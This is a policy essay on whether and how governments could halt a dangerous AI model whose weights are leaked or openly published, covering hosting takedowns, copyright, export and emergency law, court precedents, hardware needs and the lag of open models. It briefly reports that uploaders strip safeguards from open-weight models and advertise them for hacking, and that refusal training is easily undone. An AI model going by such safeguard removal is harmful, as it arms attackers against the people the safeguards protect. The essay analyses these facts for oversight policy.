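In a leak, someone makes the weights public without the developer's permission. There may be only a few copies at first, and the people who have them hold no license, so the developer can use copyright and trade-secret law against them. The time available depends partly on the size of the file. On a fast office connection of one gigabit a second, downloading the most compressed version of Beam and then the full one would take roughly:

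300 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit a second = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes

1,000 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 1 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A host that removed the full version within an hour would interrupt nearly every download on such a connection, but by the next morning it would be too late to stop them.

Thieves often have good reason not to publish stolen model weights, since publication would alert the developer and give rivals the same model. There may be only one stolen copy. Halting the developer's service would not affect that copy, so police and intelligence agencies would have to deal with it. If the thief is in the United States, a judge can sometimes order the seizure of the drives without warning the thief, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. If the thief works for a foreign government, a court order is unlikely to help.

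Companies also describe distillation as theft, but it doesn't involve taking the weights. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese firms of using it on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). An interim halt on the hosted model would stop further distillation, because the attacker needs the model's replies, but it would not affect a model already trained on them.

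### Where distribution can still be interrupted

The publisher can remove its own files in minutes. Anyone who wants the model afterwards has to trust a stranger's copy, which may deter hospitals and banks more than criminals. The publisher should probably keep the model's page up, replacing the files with a warning, so that existing users can learn of the problem.

The most useful place to act is the hosting site where most people get the weights. Some services fetch the weights again whenever a new server starts, so removing them from the site can interrupt even companies that already use the model, at least until an engineer finds another copy. The host may also have records of which accounts downloaded the files, which investigators could use after a leak to contact the first recipients.

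Hugging Face, the largest such site, has removed dangerous models unevenly. In early October it took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose uploader had stripped out the safeguards and advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that a similar version from the same uploader was still on the site a month later. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed for hacking, which doesn't necessarily cover every model without safeguards. The company did not explain why it removed one model and left others.

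An official order could settle which models the host must remove, but the host would still have to find modified versions of them. It can block exact duplicates by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of banned files. If someone compresses the model or trains it a little further, the fingerprint changes, and a person may have to identify the modified version.

Mirrors are copies on other hosting sites. Each needs a separate request, and a site abroad may ignore it. In 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned them. Those models were much smaller than Beam and easier to move, but the case shows why officials would want to contact all the main hosts at the same time.

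File-sharing networks have no central host. Users' computers send one another pieces of a file, which remains available as long as someone with a complete copy keeps sharing it. Published models already circulate this way, according to 0dev's *Torrenting emerges as a legal decentralized alternative for downloading AI models*. Authorities can pursue individual users or ask search engines and index sites to remove links, which makes the file harder to find, but neither measure removes it from the network.

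### Copyright notices are the wrong tool for a halt

Most takedowns on these sites use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects a host from copyright claims if it promptly removes material after a complaint. If the uploader objects with a counter-notice, the host normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face follows the same timetable.

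A DMCA takedown is fast, but only copyright owners can request one, and a government worried about a dangerous model usually doesn't own the copyright. The developer can't use the DMCA against people who are following an open license, because they haven't infringed anything, so takedowns are mainly useful against leaks. Even then, it is unsettled whether the developer owns a copyright in the weights, because US copyright protects human authorship and an algorithm sets the weights.

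The leak of Meta's LLaMA language models gives some idea of what takedown notices achieve. In February 2023 Meta announced the models and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to sites including Hugging Face and GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and some copies came down. The file-sharing copies stayed available, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller models on laptops. That July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for nearly anyone to download, though it is unclear how much the leak influenced the decision.

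The second leak involved source code, not model weights. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). A file of about 60 megabytes in a routine update exposed 512,000 lines of code. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) credits security researcher Chaofan Shou with discovering the leak. Trend Micro found that people had copied the code to thousands of GitHub pages within hours.

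Anthropic withdrew the update and sent copyright notices. GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, or project pages, including the best-known copy and everything derived from it, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The takedown was fast but too broad. NCT, citing TechCrunch, reports that it also affected legitimate copies of material Anthropic had published on purpose, and that the company retracted most of the notice within hours. Meanwhile, the code had reached decentralized platforms that don't respond to such notices, according to wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*.

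The takedowns removed the copies that were easiest to find but did not make the code secret again. Leaked weights might spread more slowly, since even the compressed version of Beam is about 5,000 times larger than the Claude Code file. But people would have more reasons to want a leading model than they had to want the source code of a programming tool.

### Export law stops at publication

The Commerce Department's export regulations don't apply to most published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example on a public website.

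Openly published weights almost certainly qualify as "published" under the export rules, because they are either technology or software, and both can be "published". The Biden administration's rule on model weights, which the Trump administration abandoned, also left published weights uncontrolled. An "is informed" letter like the one Anthropic received therefore couldn't restrict exports of Beam's published weights, even if the model proved alarming. Commerce could still forbid Americans to help a foreign military-intelligence agency use them, because that restriction covers people's actions as well as the item.

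Weights released under restrictive licenses and leaked weights are harder to classify. Some licenses forbid certain uses or require users to accept conditions before downloading. A ban on using the model for crime probably isn't a restriction on "further dissemination", but a ban on passing the file to anyone else would be. For leaks, the test is whether the material "has been made available to the public", not whether the person who posted it had permission. On a literal reading, a thief could end export control over a model by uploading it. A court might resist that conclusion, at least for the thief, but by then Commerce could do little to control the weights.

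Harvard Law Review suggests that the exception also gave Anthropic a "plausible out" in June, since Fable was widely available. That argument seems weak, because Anthropic had never published Fable's weights.

Commerce can narrow the exception, and has done so before. Some published encryption software remains controlled. In 2020, the department added a paragraph that keeps control over files for making guns if someone posts them online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or similar machine. Commerce could try to write a similar paragraph for AI models with dangerous hacking or biological abilities, because weights, like those files, make a machine do something when a person loads them.

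Under such a rule, an American host would need a license to let foreigners download the model, and might remove it for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable. The rule could be worth imposing in the first hours after a release. It would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects publication, and foreign hosts with copies could ignore it and keep distributing them. It would be more useful as a threat that made developers consult Commerce before publishing.

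China is taking a similar approach to published technology, which matters because the best open-weight models are Chinese. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Officials might therefore delay a release, but the draft would give them no export control over weights that are already public.

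### The exception in emergency law

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can't directly or indirectly block the import or export of "informational materials", "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The examples in GovInfo's *§ 1702. Presidential authorities* include films, photographs, compact disks and CD-ROMs. Congress last revised the list in 1994, so it doesn't mention model weights.

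The wording is broad enough to cover a published file of numbers. The Treasury's standard definition also supports this reading, because it connects this exception to the one in export law. *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306* excludes from protection controlled software that is "not publicly available" under the export rules. Published software therefore looks protected, and weights that count as published in export law have a good claim to the same treatment.

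The government could answer that Congress meant to protect books and ideas, not a working tool for breaking into computers. It could also cite a separate exclusion for exports that other laws control to prevent the spread of weapons or terrorism. But that exclusion refers to two sections that Congress repealed in 2018, when it replaced the old export law. *OFAC IEEPA ECRA* observes that the new law may have indirectly changed the exception's scope. A judge would have to decide whether it did, preferably before an emergency.

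### Spycatcher: an interim order before and after publication

Courts have often had to decide whether to keep an order in force after the information it protected has become public. In 1986 Britain was trying to stop the publication of *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former Security Service officer. On July 11 the Attorney General obtained interim injunctions that stopped the Observer and the Guardian from printing Wright's disclosures before a trial. A third newspaper, the Sunday Times, published extracts on July 12, 1987, according to Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament. The book came out in the United States two days later.

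Britons could then order the book from abroad, and the government didn't try to ban imports. The House of Lords, at that time Britain's highest court, nevertheless continued the injunctions on July 30, and they lasted until October 1988.

In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the injunctions were justified until July 30, 1987, but violated the newspapers' freedom of expression after that. At first the book existed only as a manuscript, nobody knew exactly what was in it, and printing the material would have made a later victory for the government worthless. Publication in America then destroyed the secret. By that point the government mainly wanted to protect the service's reputation and discourage other former officers from writing memoirs, which the judges didn't consider enough to justify silencing newspapers.

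The earlier half of the ruling helps the case for an interim halt on a planned release. Officials can't always know how dangerous a model is, and waiting until they know may make any order pointless. The court tolerated a delay of just over a year, partly because the events in the book were already old. A halt of a few weeks would be much shorter, although the court also warned that even a short delay can deprive news of its value.

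The later half of the ruling applies less neatly to model weights, because a secret loses most of its value once it is public, while the danger from a published model can keep growing as more people run it. The court acknowledged the difference between a few imported books and mass publication in the press, but still found the injunctions unjustified. A government could make a stronger argument from that difference with weights, because reducing the number of users might prevent attacks. It would have to show that its order did reduce the number, and couldn't rely on wanting to make an example of the developer.

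### Bank Julius Baer: an order that advertised the leak

In February 2008 the Swiss bank Julius Baer sued WikiLeaks, which had published stolen documents about its clients. WikiLeaks didn't appear in court. The bank reached an agreement with Dynadot, the California company that had registered the address wikileaks.org, and on February 15 Judge Jeffrey White approved an injunction requiring Dynadot to lock the address.

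Two weeks later White dissolved the injunction. He wrote in *Bank Julius Baer & Co. Ltd v. WikiLeaks* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2008) that it had produced "exactly the opposite effect as was intended". Mirror sites in several countries carried the documents, and more people learned where to find them from news coverage of the order. White also doubted that a court could restrict the speech without violating the First Amendment. If any order was possible, he thought it should be narrower, perhaps requiring WikiLeaks to remove the names of clients.

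White's practical point applies to AI better than anything else in the three cases. A public order to remove a model would show everyone that the government considered it unusually powerful, and some people would download it for that reason. Officials should therefore contact the main hosts before announcing anything. But the bank's documents were easier to copy than Beam would be, and anyone could read them on an ordinary computer, so a similar order against weights might fail less completely.

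White's narrower remedy wouldn't work for published weights. A website can redact a client's name and leave the rest of a document readable, but nobody can reliably remove one dangerous ability from a model that others have already downloaded. White also doubted that his court had jurisdiction, because a foreign bank was suing largely foreign defendants. The US government wouldn't face that problem, because it can bring its own cases in federal court.

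### Van Loon: software that nobody can control

Tornado Cash is a program that mixes many people's cryptocurrency, making payments hard to trace. It runs on a blockchain, a public record kept by a network of independent computers. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned it under emergency law, and six users sued.

By then the developers could no longer change the central parts of the program. In 2020 they had held a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants that permanently removed everyone's control over at least twenty pieces of its code. Anyone, including the North Koreans, could keep using that code whatever the Treasury did.

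The appeals court ruled for the users in November 2024. The law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willett (2024) wrote in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that property has to be something a person can own, and that nobody could own code that nobody could alter, remove or keep others from using. The court distinguished this code from other parts of Tornado Cash that the developers could still disconnect. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

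Published weights resemble Tornado Cash in that the developer has permanently given up control, so no one can carry out an order against "the model." But Tornado Cash's code ran on a shared network that no user could turn off, while a copy of Beam runs on a particular server. The server's owner can delete the file, refuse to share it and switch off the machine. *Van Loon* therefore wouldn't protect that owner from an otherwise lawful order.

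The ruling also interprets only one word in one statute. Export law covers "items" regardless of who owns them, and Willett suggested that Congress might update the emergency law for modern technology. The decision did not protect the people involved. US prosecutors had already charged two of Tornado Cash's developers with money laundering. An AI company could likewise face penalties for a reckless release if Congress made that an offense, but punishing the company would not recover the weights.

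### A shutdown duty that a publisher couldn't meet

The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't solve this problem, because it covers only companies that offer a model as a service. The U.S. House of Representatives draft requires the Secretary of Homeland Security, when updating the definitions, to consider how a company makes its weights available, so a later rule might cover publishers of weights.

But every company the act covers must be able to stop inference and shut its model down, and a publisher can do that only on its own servers. If regulators applied the duty to every copy, a large commercial developer would break the law on the day it published its weights. The act would in effect ban such companies from openly releasing the most expensive models. There are serious arguments for a ban, including the difficulty of halting a model after publication, and serious arguments against it, since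 many researchers and smaller companies depend on open models. Congress should decide the question openly rather than leave it to a definition that the department updates once a year.

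## Running the copies

Once a model's weights are published, officials can't enforce a halt on everyone who has a copy, but many of those people can't run the model. The amount of hardware the model needs determines who can use a copy and how many of those users officials could find.

Kimi K3 is a good example because it is one of the strongest open-weight models and also one of the largest. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced it on July 16, 2026, and published its 2.8 trillion weights on July 27. If each weight takes up 4 bits, a 10-gigabit link, which is common in data centers, could move the file in about 19 minutes:

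2.8 trillion weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1,400 gigabytes

1,400 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 10 gigabits a second = 1,120 seconds

Anthropic took 4 hours and 38 minutes to withdraw Fable after the June letter. In that time, about 15 copies of K3 could have been sent over the link, one after another.

The published file is somewhat larger because Moonshot stored some parts of the model at higher precision. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out AI chips, gives its size as 1,561 gigabytes. At that size each copy takes about 21 minutes, so the number falls to 13.

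A real release would spread much faster, since a hosting site serves many people at once and each of them can pass the file on. If everyone who had the file sent out one copy every 21 minutes, the number of copies would double each time, and one copy would become 8,192 in about four and a half hours. Few people have such a fast connection, so this is an upper limit for that kind of sharing, but an order that takes an afternoon to carry out would still come too late.

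Commercial hosts were just as quick. Willison (2026) reports that seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day the weights came out. The host Umans had no agreement with Moonshot and started from the same public download as everyone else, according to its *Kimi K3 from day zero*.

### Which servers can hold Kimi K3

Anyone can store K3 on a 2-terabyte drive. Running it at a useful speed is much harder, because the chips must hold all the weights in their own fast memory. Most of K3's weights belong to 896 blocks called experts. The model uses only 16 of these for each token, but it may use any of the others for the next one.

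The table uses Spheron's figures, with its rental prices as of November 12. These are spot prices, which means the provider can take the machines back without notice.

| Nvidia chips | Total chip memory | Does the file fit? | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes, with 743 GB to spare | $53.92 |
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | No, it is 25 GB too large | – |
| 16 B200 | 3,072 GB | Yes | $83.52 |
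| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | Yes, with very little working memory | $70.40 |

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular program for running models, gives the same minimums for the B300 and B200 and adds that eight AMD MI355X chips also work. Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's October update, on two of its own systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A control built only into American chips would therefore miss some of the machines that can run it.

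Spheron tested K3.1 Pro, whose file is the same size, on one server with eight B300 chips. The server handled 64 requests at once and produced 2,073 tokens a second, or about 32 for each request, which is faster than most people read. If a typical user is waiting for an answer a tenth of the time, one server could support around 640 users. Output cost $6.65 per million tokens.

Renting the same server for the eighteen days of the June halt would cost:

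$53.92 × 24 hours × 18 days ≈ $23,300

A small company could afford that, and so could a criminal group.

Older chips are much less practical. Spheron cites a 32-chip H100 installation that produced only 14 tokens a second across four requests. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* puts the cost of K3 at $4.85 per million tokens on H200 chips, 44 times the $0.11 on B300s. SemiAnalysis also counts the text a model reads, so its prices aren't comparable with Spheron's, but the ratio shows how much more a user would pay on older machines.

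Compression helps a little. According to Featherless, another hosting company, the smallest version that still behaves like K3 takes up 861 gigabytes and needs a server with eight H200 chips. K3 can also run from a server's ordinary memory, without AI chips, but slowly. Each token requires the machine to read about 52 gigabytes of weights, and ordinary memory delivers about 576 gigabytes a second:

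576 ÷ 52 ≈ 11 tokens a second

Featherless expects the real speed to be well below this, which would be tolerable for a job left to run overnight but too slow for an AI agent.

### Hosts that could receive an order

Most K3 users will never own or rent a machine like these. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few to run it on their own infrastructure because of the cost, and big cloud companies remain the main route to business customers. Google Cloud published instructions for running K3 on its machines on the first day, and CoreWeave also offers it. Both are American companies with legal departments and could remove K3 from their catalogs within hours if a law required it.

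Moonshot AI has some control over the large hosts too. Its license for K3 lets anyone copy, modify and retrain the model, but a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected notes that almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed this amount. A developer that publishes under an ordinary open-source license has no such control over its hosts.

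If Chinese regulators ordered Moonshot to halt K3, Moonshot might be able to suspend those agreements, depending on their terms. American officials can't give Moonshot that order, but they could go to the American hosts directly. Neither route covers a company that runs K3 only for its own staff, because the license exempts internal use. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also not cover small hosts.

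An order to remove K3 from catalogs would also miss cloud customers who rent bare chips and load K3 privately.

### Models that fit on a home computer

Officials may have no hosting provider to contact about smaller models, because people can run them on a gaming computer at home. A list of every data center would not include these computers, and no government keeps a register of graphics cards.

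Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate, its latest on this subject, that models small enough for consumer chips match the best AI within a year. If that still holds, a home computer could run something as capable as Fable 5 by June 2027. Small models sometimes do better on benchmarks than in unfamiliar work, so a matching score may overstate their ability. Still, a halt on Fable that lasted more than a year would probably restrict only that product, while people ran equally capable models at home.

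### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of overall ability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, it estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leading the open-weight group.

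Government testers have produced similar numbers. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with closed models released four and six months earlier.

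| Measured by | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

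Open models appear further behind in hacking than overall in Epoch AI's figures, but less far behind in CAISI's. The testers used different tasks and models, so the difference between four months and seven probably doesn't mean much.

A more serious uncertainty is how long open models will take to match the most dangerous closed ones. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured came in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The open models it tested had caught up only with closed models from February and earlier, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether they will repeat the April jump. Matching the April models could take longer than seven months.

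### How much time a halt on one model buys

A halt on a closed model limits access to its abilities only until people can get them elsewhere. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. With a four-month lag, open-weight users would have had a comparable model around October 9, even if the government had never lifted the June order.

The actual date was not much later. On October 23, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as a hosted model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models. Claude Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable, scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than K3.1 Pro, at 58. Moonshot published the weights in early November. By that measure, a permanent halt on Fable would have gained about five months. It might have gained more time against hacking, since Moonshot rates K3.1 Pro behind the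 best closed models at hacking.

Other closed models could further reduce the time the halt gains. GPT-5.5 could already find the software flaws at issue in June, so the halt gained no time for that task. To gain more time, a government would have to stop every developer with a comparable model. If it stopped only the American ones, Chinese developers could keep training and publishing, and might catch up in roughly the time it took them before.

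Even a few months can be valuable if people use them. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Defenders also have to get those fixes to users quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

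The June order wasted some of this time because it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing for at least two weeks. A halt meant to give defenders a head start should exempt them as soon as it begins.

### Further training can make a copy more dangerous

With more training, a copied model can improve after the halt. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, released about three months after the original. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of the released version. Without those cuts, the model solved 90.5 percent.

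GLM-5.3 followed the same pattern. It was released only two months after GLM-5.2, and SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai, the model's developer, as attributing every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model.

Officials who assess a published model therefore can't assume that its test results show the most it could ever do. A halt on K3 in August could have stopped Moonshot from releasing an update, but anyone with the weights would still have had the starting point for one.

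But few of those people could have repeated Moonshot's work. Large-scale reinforcement learning takes expertise and weeks on thousands of chips, even for a smaller model like Beam. Established companies do build on other developers' weights. Cursor, which makes programming tools, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2, according to Fortune (2026). An order could name such companies and prohibit further training of the halted model. Their cloud providers would at least notice a job that occupied thousands of chips.

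Removing safeguards takes much less effort than adding abilities. AISI notes that people with a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. A halt on large training runs would not prevent this.

### Learning from a model's answers

Developers can also transfer a halted model's abilities to a new model by training it on the halted model's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

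Halting a hosted model ends this kind of collection, but every copy of an open-weight model can keep producing answers. Such collection is often legitimate. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the training data for its Inkling model. At the speed Spheron measured, one K3.1 Pro server produces about 179 million tokens a day, or 16 million answers in about three months if answers average 1,000 tokens.

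It is unclear how much developers gain from this. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that imitating American models accounts for at most a relatively small part of K3's ability, and that Moonshot solved many of the same engineering problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. That is an outsider's judgment, but K3's new, more efficient architecture supports it, since a developer can't get one just by copying answers. If Interconnects is right, cutting off access to Claude would slow Chinese developers somewhat but not stop them.

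### Training across many sites

A halt on training is easiest to enforce when the chips are in one place. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every small step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each group of chips train separately for a while and then share a compressed summary of what it has learned, so the groups can be far apart and connect over the public internet.

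These projects are still small. In 2024 a company called Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on servers spread over three continents. In early 2026 the Covenant-72B project trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

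Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about twelve times as many as the largest volunteer project, and K3 is a far larger model. Volunteers therefore can't yet realistically get around a halt by training a new frontier model on dispersed computers, though the largest such project used about eight times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1 had little more than a year earlier.

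Improving an existing copy is better suited to scattered machines, because most of the chips in reinforcement learning only do inference. These chips need to send back their attempts at each task rather than constant updates to the weights. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to improve a 32-billion-weight model with chips from many contributors. Someone would still have to coordinate the work and combine the results, so investigators could look for that person or company.

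Large developers also divide training among sites. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several of its own data centers. This makes a power cut harder to organize, because officials would have to cut off every site at about the same time. The number of sites matters less for a legal halt than the number of owners, because a single order to Google would cover all of its data centers.

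### What stopping the hosts would achieve

All this might suggest that halting a published model is pointless. But most harm from a popular model depends on many people using it, and that takes a lot of hardware. Three days after Moonshot unveiled K3, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. At the rate Spheron measured, handling a million requests at once would take:

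1,000,000 ÷ 64 ≈ 15,600 servers, or about 125,000 B300 chips

Only large companies have that many. If they stopped hosting K3, most users would lose access or have to pay for their own servers. That would sharply reduce harm from, say, a model that gave dangerous medical advice, because patients and clinics wouldn't seek out a private copy.

Copies also stop receiving updates. A copy of the original K3 still solves about a third of Moonshot's hacking tasks, while newer models solve most of them. An outdated copy should become less useful to an attacker as defenders adopt better tools and repair the flaws that older models can find. But honest users who keep running the model also miss any corrections to its faults.

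Stopping the hosts does much less against a few capable attackers. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It allows each attempt 100 million tokens, and one rented server could produce more than that every day. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, but attackers with a better model would need only one server and enough time.

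Interconnects raises a related objection, that banning Chinese open-weight models in the United States would leave American companies with models that refuse many security tasks, while attackers abroad used unrestricted ones to probe their defenses. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban, but an interim halt could avoid most of the problem by letting hosts keep serving listed security teams, hospitals and utilities, much as the government did when it restored Mythos 5 to selected institutions.

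The best time to halt an open-weight model is still before its weights are published. Moonshot offered K3 as a hosted model for eleven days before publishing its weights, and K3.1 Pro for about twelve. During those days Moonshot controlled every copy, and testers anywhere could try the model. If testers had found a serious danger, the Chinese government could have stopped publication with a single order to Moonshot, and other governments could have asked it to.
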